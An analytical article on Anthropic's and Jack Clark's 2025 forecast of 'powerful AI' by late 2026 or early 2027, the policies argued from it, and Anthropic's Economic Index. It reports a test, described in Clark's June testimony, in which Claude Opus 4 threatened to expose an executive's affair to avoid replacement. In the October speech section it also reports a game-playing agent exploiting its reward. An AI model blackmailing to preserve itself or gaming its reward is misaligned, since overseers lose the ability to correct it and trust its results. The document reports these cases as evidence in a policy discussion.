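# Jack Clark's 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" and the policies argued from it

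## What Clark and Anthropic forecast, in their own words

In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and then its head of policy, told the US government and the public that AI systems on a par with Nobel Prize winners could exist by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such systems "powerful AI". The company included the forecast in a filing to the White House, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a more cautious version the year before. Clark and Anthropic used the forecast to argue for tighter export controls on chips, government testing of AI models and a great deal of new electricity supply. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AI of this kind.

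Clark is from Brighton, England, and has a background in the humanities. He came to AI as a reporter, covering distributed computing, quantum computers and AI research for outlets such as *The Register* and *Bloomberg Businessweek*. He joined OpenAI soon after its founding and became its policy director before co-founding Anthropic. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that he says reaches 70,000 readers a week.

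In early March 2025 Clark promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year about how fast powerful AI was arriving. Willison (2025) quoted the promise in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, a blog post named after the Politico interview it links to. Willison tended to ignore predictions with this much hype, especially from labs that were raising money and trying to influence policy, but took Clark more seriously because of his newsletter, Import AI. In the March 24 issue, *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025) wrote that he also wanted to be more open as an individual. He believed that powerful systems would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and worried about backing policies that make sense only if "short timelines" are right, that is, if transformative AI is at most a few years away.

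### What counts as powerful AI

The fullest official definition is in an unsigned ten-page submission of March 6, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) gave powerful AI four properties:

- **Intellect.** The system matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It could, for example, prove a theorem that mathematicians had left open.
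- **Interfaces.** It can use everything that a person doing digital work uses: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Asked to restock a laboratory, it could browse suppliers' websites, compare the products and place the order.
- **Autonomy.** It reasons through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. A manager might hand it a large program to write from scratch on Monday and, apart from a question or two, hear nothing until the following week.
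- **Physical reach.** It controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It could run a robot that grows cells, look at the results and change the next experiment.

Most of this comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described a slightly more capable system than the submission later did. Amodei's system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and better at digital work than the most capable people in the world. He also estimated the number of copies and their speed, which Anthropic left out of its four properties. The computers used to train the system could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the speed on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps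 20. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as colleagues do, with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

One million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much work in an hour as ten million people, if speed of thought is what limits the work. Amodei summarizes the whole description as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Clark and Anthropic repeated throughout 2025. Since a single system with the four properties would be only one genius, the forecast depends on having enough chips and electricity to run the copies, as well as on the scientific achievement of building the system.

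Amodei did not think such a country would transform the world overnight. Cells grow at their own pace, some data do not exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and clinical trials take years, partly because of legal requirements. Clark was similarly cautious about the economy. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview that the economist Tyler Cowen recorded on March 28, Clark expected AI to bring growth of 3 to 5 percent, while some enthusiasts predict 20 to 30 percent. The forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, so ordinary economic growth in early 2027 would not refute it.

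### The dated statements

Anthropic and Clark restated the timing repeatedly in 2025, usually in different words. Anthropic published a summary of the filing on its website the day it was filed. Politico had published its interview, *5 Questions for Jack Clark* (2025), by March 8. On June 25 Clark testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His prepared text is *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), and the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), includes the answers he gave afterward. In September Clark returned to the forecast in a reply on X.

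| Date | Speaker | Event forecast | Date given | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI comes | As early as 2026 | "Could"; might also take much longer |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, unsigned web summary | Powerful AI emerges | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, unsigned submission, first page | Someone builds powerful AI | During "this Administration", so by January 2029 | "Will" |
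| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, same submission, second page | Powerful AI emerges | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" |
| March 2025 | Clark, in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* | Someone builds powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Will", introduced as "this notion" |
| June 25, 2025 | Clark, written testimony | Powerful AI is buildable | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "I believe", "could" |
| June 25, 2025 | Clark, oral answer to Rep. LaHood | "Truly transformative technology" arrives | The coming 18 months or so; end of 2026 | "We expect" |
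| June 25, 2025 | Clark, oral answer to Rep. Moulton | Someone builds "very powerful systems" | "Single-digit years" | "We believe", "going to" |
| June 25, 2025 | Clark, oral answer to Rep. Khanna | Powerful AI arrives | End of 2026 or early 2027 | "Arrives", with no hedge |
| September 2025 | Clark, reply on X | Powerful AI is buildable; many copies run | End of 2026; 2027 | On course, with many reasons it might not happen |

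The verbs matter most because they determine how to score the forecast afterwards. A person who gives an event a one-in-five chance can truthfully say that it could happen, but would mislead by saying that they expect it, since "expect" suggests a probability above one half. If no powerful AI exists by the spring of 2027, a forecast that it "will" exist by then was wrong. "We expect" counts against the forecaster, though even well-judged forecasts made at 60 percent are wrong four times in ten. Almost no outcome would prove "could" wrong. "As early as" and "as soon as" are looser still, because they give only the earliest date.

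Anthropic's web summary attributed the expectation of late 2026 or early 2027 to Amodei's essay, but Amodei had claimed less than that. He gave 2026 as the earliest plausible year, immediately warned that powerful AI could take much longer, and then set timing aside to write about what comes after. His definition mentions 2027 as the year by which he thought computing clusters would be large enough to run the millions of copies. In January 2026, Amodei returned to the softer wording in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he described the earlier essay as saying that powerful AI might be one or two years away but might also be considerably further off. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had already noticed that "could" had become a most likely date, and that the firmer claim then disappeared from Anthropic's posts for a while.

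Anthropic gave three time frames in the submission. On the opening page, it stated without qualification that powerful AI will exist before the presidential term ends in January 2029. On the next page, it gave a window that could begin in late 2026 and includes all of 2027. The window in the web summary ended at "early 2027", so an official who read only the summary would have come away with a different forecast. A page later in the submission, Anthropic anticipated dramatic advances over the next two to four years, especially in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The three time frames are consistent if the company was confident about 2029 and only hopeful or fearful about 2026.

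The arrival of powerful AI could mean any of three events. Powerful AI is *buildable* once the methods, chips and money are in place, whether or not anybody has used them. It is *built* when a developer has finished training it, which may happen inside a company months before outsiders hear of it. It is *widely running* when many copies are at work, and only then is there a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the September reply, Clark had the system buildable at the end of 2026 and many copies running in 2027, a gap of about a year at most. The gap might be short because, as Amodei points out, the computers used to train the system can be reused to run the copies. People outside the labs can hardly check whether such a system is buildable, because if none appears, a developer can always answer that it could have made one.

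Clark's wording of the forecast varied over the hour and forty minutes of the June hearing. Clark opened with the careful sentence from the written testimony. Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, then asked whether there was a middle ground on a moratorium on state AI laws, and Clark replied that extremely powerful systems were coming within 18 months or so, which from that day meant late December 2026. Clark told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, "single-digit years", which could mean up to nine. Clark told Jill Tokuda of Hawaii that "if we are right", truly powerful systems would exist in several years, and that Congress should be ready to discuss the social consequences in three or four. Near the end, Ro Khanna of California asked when the government should have its safety tests ready. Clark answered that it should ideally take no more than a year, since the timeline he had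 been describing was that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

Some of the variation in how firmly the forecast was worded surely comes from the looseness of speech, but the web summary was an edited text and is among the firmest versions. A statement's purpose is a better predictor of its wording. At the hearing, Clark's firmest versions came in answers about what Congress or the government should do soon. His terms also shifted. A system could be "truly transformative technology" without meeting the four-part definition. On balance, the statements read as coming from someone who thought late 2026 or early 2027 the most likely time, knew that this could easily be wrong, and did not always say so.

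Neither Clark nor Anthropic attached a probability to any of these forecasts, though doing so would have settled most of these questions. Greenblatt had to assume one, about 50 percent, to test the claim. Clark has since given numbers for his 2026 forecast of AI that trains its own successor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

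### The October 2025 speech

The March documents contain little argument for so large a forecast. Anthropic cited "current research trajectories" in the submission and the improved abilities of two new products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, on its website. Clark was more specific with Politico. He said that in 2024 a model that made a mistake went on compounding it, while the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often noticed the error unprompted and went back to fix it. This is a real change in what a system can do without supervision, and long autonomous tasks depend on it, but it does not establish when powerful AI will arrive.

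Clark made the longer case in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech he gave that October at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, soon attacked it. Clark did not name a year for powerful AI. He argued from what he had seen since 2012, when a neural network trained with more data and computing power than its rivals won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Game-playing systems and language models followed, and each time more computation brought abilities that few people had predicted. Clark said he was a sceptic by temperament, but a decade of these results had worn down his doubts, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He also said the leading labs had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

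The labs' spending shows what they believed, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because they could all be wrong together. The record of scaling is better evidence, though it supports further progress more strongly than it supports the arrival of powerful AI by early 2027. Clark's account of AI's part in its own development bears most directly on speed. He said in October 2025 that AI had been useless for building AI about four years earlier, had made programmers slightly faster about two years earlier, and was now improving pieces of its successors with growing independence. He was explicit that this was not yet self-improving AI, and left the audience to imagine what the next one or two years would bring.

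Clark's fear drew on an example from 2016, when he and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle one spot forever, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark saw the same problem in a chatbot trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since the training rewards scoring well on the measure, which is not quite the same as being helpful.

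Clark also cited situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests a model recognises what it is and its circumstances, for instance that it is an AI tool. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, had found a jump in such signs. Clark compared it to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer. In a preamble to the published speech, he wrote that his worry did not depend on whether the machines are conscious. The behaviour alarmed him as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict.

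That argument is sound, but Clark does not quite keep to it in the speech. He called the system that is starting to help design its successor "increasingly self-aware", and inferred that it would surely one day think for itself about how it wants to be designed. Nobody understands this apparent self-awareness, so it cannot support such a definite conclusion. The more modest claim is worrying enough, since developers are letting systems they cannot predict do a growing share of the work on the next systems.

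Clark asked the audience, many of them AI researchers and policy people, to talk less about the catastrophes that most interested them and to listen more to unions, religious leaders and anyone else with a stake. A schoolteacher in his wife's family had told him about a nightmare of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming but unable to do anything. He guessed that many people were now having similar dreams about AI, and he wanted the public to turn such anxieties into demands on companies like his own. People worried about jobs, he said, should force the labs to share economic data. Those worried about children or mental health should force the labs to monitor for harm and report what they find, and those worried about misaligned AI should force them to publish details of the problem. Clark said that a crisis would surely come and that disclosure rules had to be in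 place beforehand.

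## What the forecast was used to ask of government

Most of what Anthropic wanted from the US government takes years to prepare. Power plants and transmission lines need permits, export rules need inspectors, and anyone who tests an AI model for help with biological weapons needs scientific training and a security clearance. A government can reasonably put this work off if it expects powerful AI in twenty years, but if it expects it within a single presidential term, it has to start before anyone can know whether the forecast is right. Anthropic built the March 2025 submission on this reasoning. Axios reported that Amodei and Clark would press the case the following week in meetings with Trump administration officials and congressional Republicans.

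### The March requests

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which the administration soon renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop security tests with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and AI developers. To support its case, Anthropic reported worrying improvements in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help with parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making such weapons, even when they were obviously malicious. Anthropic thought developers should have to test for critical risks if evidence of them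 emerged, but that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence.

On chips, Anthropic mainly targeted the H20, which Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China and which existing controls did not cover. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for initially training a model but excels at generating text. Generating text matters because developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

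Anthropic also worried about smuggling through third countries. Under a January 2025 Commerce Department rule, buyers in a middle tier of countries could order just under 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and these orders didn't count toward the rule's caps. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but did not propose a number. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It asked the government to spend more on export enforcement and to restrict exports of certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

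Chip controls do little to help if a rival can steal the finished model. Anthropic therefore asked for channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share warnings, faster security clearances for the companies' staff, and NIST security standards for the computers that train and run models. It suggested giving companies an incentive by requiring better security in any system the federal government buys.

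The largest request was for electricity. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require a cluster drawing about five gigawatts, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. Meeting the target would mean adding roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors in under three years. Agencies would speed up permits and transmission lines, and might open federal land to power stations and data centers. Anthropic also wanted the administration to identify every place where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give them AI for that work. Its examples included tax processing and backlogs at the Social Security Administration.

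These requests depend on the forecast to very different degrees. A government that learns to test models in 2026 loses little if powerful AI comes in 2032, since existing models already raise some of the same concerns. The energy target of fifty gigawatts by 2027 makes sense only if demand grows as fast as forecast. Clark's worry about backing policies that only short timelines can justify applies mostly to this target and to some extent to chip controls. Those controls may also give China more reason to build its own chips.

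### The June testimony

When Clark testified to the House Select Committee on June 25, he asked for much the same things, putting chips, testing and government adoption first and the 50 gigawatts in an addendum. He also developed his argument, telling a committee preoccupied with China that winning the race to powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient", because the winner would still have to deal with accidents and with misuse, such as someone using a model that is good at biology for the dangerous parts of biology.

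To illustrate the risk of accidents, Clark described an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The testers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another system and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark called the setup extreme and said that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world, but models from every major lab did similar things when tested. He said America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

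His evidence for that contrast was Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models. On national security tests, both the original R1, released in January 2025, and the late May update were about six months behind the US frontier when they came out. In one test, each model had to speed up the training of another AI model. The original R1 achieved a median speedup of 0.4 percent and the May version 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced human engineer. On tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the May version scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. However, R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

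DeepSeek's safeguards lagged by much more than six months. The May version of R1 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, while two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 24 questions. The Claude models still let about half of the questions through.

Anthropic was not an ideal source, because it was testing a rival's model with private questions and outsiders could not repeat the tests. Clark reasonably defended the secrecy by noting that developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and that some public results had made the new R1 look close to the frontier when Anthropic's private tests did not. He concluded that the government should design and run tests itself, which would also remove the need to take Anthropic's word for the results.

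The six-month figure is a problem for the case about the race, because on Clark's dates a rival six months behind would have powerful AI by about the middle of 2027. That would leave little time to use the lead to make the technology safe. Clark answered that the chip controls had not yet had their full effect and that Congress should strengthen them.

### What the Action Plan granted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, and Anthropic published an unsigned response the same day. Anthropic was pleased with most of the plan and said many of the recommendations reflected its own.

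| Anthropic's request in March | In the Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing for national security risks | CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with developers; agencies to recruit leading AI researchers | Largely met, with testing still voluntary |
| 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land for data centers and power plants, a stronger grid | Met in direction, with no gigawatt target |
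| AI across federal offices | Frontier language models for all employees whose work could benefit | Met |
| Security at AI companies | Defense, security and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders | Partly met |
| Controls on the H20 and a lower threshold for unlicensed orders | Location checks on chips, more monitoring abroad, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines | Enforcement strengthened; no mention of the H20 or the threshold |
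| More disclosure by AI companies | No disclosure duty | Not met |

The government adopted many of the policies Anthropic wanted, but this overlap does not show that the forecast persuaded anyone. The administration received more than 10,000 public comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), and officials could want to beat China and build power plants without relying on Anthropic's dates. The plan contains no forecast of powerful AI. The closest the White House came was to say that the most powerful systems may pose new security risks "in the near future". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted in *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that the document conspicuously avoids artificial general intelligence.

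In the Brookings collection, Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies that had just lost staff in large purges could keep or recruit the experts needed to carry out the plan. That would be a serious problem if powerful AI were eighteen months away, because an evaluation team takes time to assemble.

Anthropic's sharpest complaint was about a decision outside the plan. The administration had restricted sales of the H20 chip to China after March, then reversed itself shortly before the plan came out. In its response, Anthropic argued that new reasoning models perform better when they can use more computation on a task, and that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory, limits how much they can use. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20 but struggled to make enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Anthropic added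 that American sales would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. The technical argument is convincing about what China would gain, but less informative about how long the advantage would last, which depends on how fast Huawei improves.

Anthropic's July response also differed from its March submission in two ways. In March it had asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share information about how they test and secure their models. By July it wanted the law to require disclosure, and it regretted that the White House had not done more. It also wrote that powerful AI would arrive "in the coming years", less than a month after Clark had told Congress to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. This need not mean that anyone at Anthropic had lost confidence in those dates, since Clark repeated them in September. None of the requests in the response depended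 on a particular year, and a vaguer phrase was easier to defend.

### Disclosure rules and the states

The proposed requirement dates from July 7, when Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out a framework for federal, state or international use. It would cover only the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic floated cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and invited startups to comment on them. A covered company would have to:

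- write a plan for assessing and reducing the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and of harm from models acting on their own against their makers' intentions;
- publish the plan, with sensitive details blacked out, and certify that it is following it;
- publish a summary of its tests, their results and its precautions whenever it releases a model.

To enforce the framework, the law would prohibit a company from making false statements about following its plan, and existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported violations. The framework sets no limit on how much risk a company may take, so a developer with a weak plan could comply by following it honestly. Anthropic defended this by arguing that testing methods go out of date within months and that disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

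A week later, Clark (2025) tied the same idea to the forecast in his newsletter, *Import AI 420*, while discussing a Carnegie Endowment proposal to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of particular models or uses. Writing as "Jack who is at Anthropic" rather than as a newsletter writer, he said that a tiny number of private companies were building extremely powerful technology and that existing regulation did not give the public enough information about it. He argued that if people were right about AI timelines, the public should know more. This conclusion is modest, and it would remain reasonable if the forecast were wrong by several years.

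Anthropic said it preferred one federal standard but would not accept a ban on state laws before one existed. In the spring of 2025, congressional Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this in a *New York Times* op-ed in June. Quartz quoted him as saying that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". This argument depends less on the exact date than any other Anthropic made from its forecast, because a ten-year ban is a bad idea even if powerful AI takes six years instead of two. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

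Clark was much less enthusiastic about an actual state bill, the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and which would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported Clark's concerns that key definitions were overly broad or unclear and that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies". Clark also objected to a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and to the possibility of multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Bores was more convincing about smaller companies, because few businesses that spend so much on training are small, and Anthropic's own framework a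 few weeks later had a revenue cutoff of a similar size.

California's SB 53 suited Anthropic better. The bill was a successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Anthropic (2025) approved of the bill's reliance on disclosure instead of technical mandates in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, published on September 8. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and pay penalties if they break their published commitments. They must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters if a company might have powerful AI for months before outsiders see it. Anthropic wanted the bill to go further in places, for instance by requiring more detail about tests. According to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's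 AI safety bill, SB 53*, Clark wrote on X that the company had long preferred a federal standard but that the industry would build powerful systems before Washington acted.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York has since aligned the RAISE Act closely with it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences as minor but meaningful. Congress had passed no equivalent by December 2026. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that in August the White House was keeping its own framework for frontier models from the public.

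### The objection from self-interest

A company that forecasts extraordinary technology, sells it and advises the government about it has several reasons to exaggerate. This was why Willison was wary in March. Anthropic was trying to influence policy. According to Transformer, it spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, while OpenAI spent $620,000.

David Sacks made a harsher accusation on X after Clark published his October speech. He wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

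Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a conciliatory reply to Sacks, which thezvi reproduced in full in *AI #138 Part 2*, Clark said that Anthropic had learned from startups among its 300,000 business customers that simple rules with an exemption for small companies would help everyone. He argued that AI should carry labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. He also warned that without sensible rules now, a later reaction could be as restrictive as the one against nuclear power. A week after the attack, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an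 early version of the exemption.

Sacks was wrong about startups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the disclosure rules it supported would apply to Anthropic but to almost no startups. His account doesn't fit the history of the state bills either. Anthropic had demanded a weaker SB 1047 and never formally endorsed it, and Clark had criticized the RAISE Act. By thezvi's account, Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a possible model for a national law. Some safety advocates had the opposite complaint. In his talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, urged the big AI companies to make their lobbying match their public talk about safety.

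A subtler form of the charge still holds. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law costs it less than it would cost a large competitor that did not. Anthropic was open about the competitive stakes, arguing that without the law companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports Amodei's answer that if Anthropic could do safety testing while growing fast, other large companies could too. Anthropic benefits commercially when careful companies are protected from being undercut, but providing that protection is also the purpose of a safety law.

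The self-interest is plainer in the requests that Sacks did not attack. If the government speeds up power for data centers, AI companies can grow faster and at lower cost, while communities near the new plants and lines bear some of the burden. If every federal employee gets an AI assistant, taxpayers pay companies like Anthropic for it. In June, Clark asked Congress for direct contracts between agencies and AI labs, without the intermediaries who add 4 to 24 months to a purchase. He also promoted Anthropic's models for the intelligence agencies in the same testimony. In July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth $200 million.

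Chip controls are a mixed case. Nvidia loses sales, Chinese competitors lose computing power, and American AI companies may find more chips available. Amodei noted that Anthropic gives up some revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. In 2026 the government also applied export controls to Anthropic itself, ordering it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. At the start of July, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government had lifted the controls on Fable.

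None of this shows whether the forecast was right. Anthropic could sincerely believe the forecast and also profit when others believe it, which is a reason to check the dates against evidence Anthropic did not produce.

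## What Anthropic's data on AI use showed

In February 2025, a month before its submission to the White House, Anthropic launched the Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people do with its own product, Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) explained the method and gave the first results. Clark and Amodei were among the paper's fifteen authors.

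### How the Index works

The Index takes its categories from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor catalogue of occupations and the nearly 20,000 tasks that make them up. A system called Clio uses Claude to sort the conversations into these categories and gives researchers only aggregate results. If a physical therapist asked Claude for a handout on exercises after a knee operation, for example, researchers would see that conversation only as part of a total.

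1. Clio checks that the conversation has something to do with a task in some occupation.
2. It looks for the closest O\*NET task. Since 20,000 tasks are too many to compare at once, Clio arranges them in a tree and chooses a branch at each level, perhaps from health care to patient education to teaching patients exercises.
3. It labels how the person and Claude worked together. Repeated refinement is a form of augmentation, in which Claude works with the person. If the therapist had taken the first draft without comment, the label would have been automation, in which Claude does the task.
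4. It groups the conversation with others on the same task. To protect privacy, it drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts.
5. The researchers assign the task to an occupation, here physical therapists, and the occupation to a broader group such as health care. They then work out each group's share of all use.

The result would be the same if a patient had asked for the handout, because the Index records the kind of task and not whether a professional was doing it. Handa and colleagues point out that someone who asks for a basic omelette recipe is not necessarily a chef.

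### The first results

The main analysis covered one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It excluded business customers. Computer and mathematical occupations, mostly software work, accounted for 37.2 percent of use but make up only about 4 percent of US employment. Arts, design and media came next with 10.3 percent. Use was highest for fairly well-paid work such as programming and low for work at both ends of the wage scale, such as that of restaurant workers and anesthesiologists.

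About 36 percent of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only 4 percent showed it in three quarters. The 36 percent figure reflects how widely people had tried Claude but is little guide to how much of anyone's work it was doing, because a task counted once it appeared in 15 out of a million conversations. Physical therapists, for example, just reached the one-quarter mark through research and patient education, without any of the hands-on treatment.

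Augmentation accounted for 57 percent of conversations and automation for 43 percent. The actual share of augmentation may be higher, since Clio's data don't show whether people rewrite Claude's answers after copying them out of the chat.

### What later editions changed

The September 2025 report added business traffic through Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. According to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), about half of use on Claude.ai in 2025 looked like automation, as did about three quarters of use on the API. This gap is unsurprising, since companies often connect Claude to their software so that no one has to type each request.

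The automation share on Claude.ai did not keep climbing. In January 2026, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reported that Claude was mostly helping people do their jobs, and in the March edition Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly. Use was also spreading across more tasks. According to The Decoder, about 49 percent of occupations now had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data, and the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24 to 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations.

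The latest edition, from June 2026, departs further from the original method. Anthropic (2026) explained that long-running work by AI agents was replacing chat, so transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. The company now samples conversations every day instead of during a single week, classifies what Claude produces, and rates how much Claude decides for itself. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

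Some of that difference comes from heavier use of the strongest models in Claude Code, but people also delegated more in Claude Code when the model was the same. This seriously limits the Index as a measure of progress toward powerful AI, because the automation share can rise when Anthropic releases a more convenient product, even if the underlying model is no better.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were not representative of the workforce, as about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics.

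### The Index as an argument for better statistics

In the March 2025 submission, Anthropic presented the Index as a model for what the government should measure. It asked for:

- questions about AI in the American Time Use Survey, separating personal from professional use and covering the type of task and the system used;
- more detail in the Annual Business Survey about which tasks companies do with AI, with language models counted separately from other AI;
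- data on workers' tasks in a form that researchers could match to O\*NET;
- tracking of how investment in AI computing relates to economic performance;
- a study, with Congress, of how AI might change what the government is able to tax.

The last request follows most directly from the forecast. If a country of geniuses in a datacenter took over much of people's paid work, more income would go to the owners of capital, and a government that relies on taxing wages would have to adjust. The survey questions cost little and would be useful no matter when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic cited the Index again in its July response to the AI Action Plan.

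On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, Clark acknowledged that the Index came from "one single firm" and said he would like to see every AI company's data linked to large-scale government statistics. Cowen doubted that such information would change much, since people know a lot about global warming and mostly keep eating meat. Clark replied that measuring carbon dioxide in parts per million had helped move large amounts of capital.

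In the submission, Anthropic also forecast that more visible, large-scale economic effects from AI would likely begin in 2025. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues, writing for the company's Anthropic Institute, described the effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, even though AI use had grown rapidly.

### What usage can reveal about the forecast

The Index counts conversations, so a two-minute question about grammar counts the same as an afternoon's work on a legal brief. It also doesn't measure the value of the work. One estimate from Claude conversations implies that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they use it for, but Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with gains of roughly 35 to 57 percent, based on field trials and companies at the frontier.

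Anthropic has since measured hours and output directly, though only among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. But people could not keep up with the agents, and even nontechnical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes less dramatic changes, with few layoffs but reduced hiring.

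The Index cannot show when powerful AI arrives, because it would not record a system that no customer had used yet. Heavy use of Claude would not confirm the forecast either, because people find many uses for systems far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner.

### Modest growth after powerful AI

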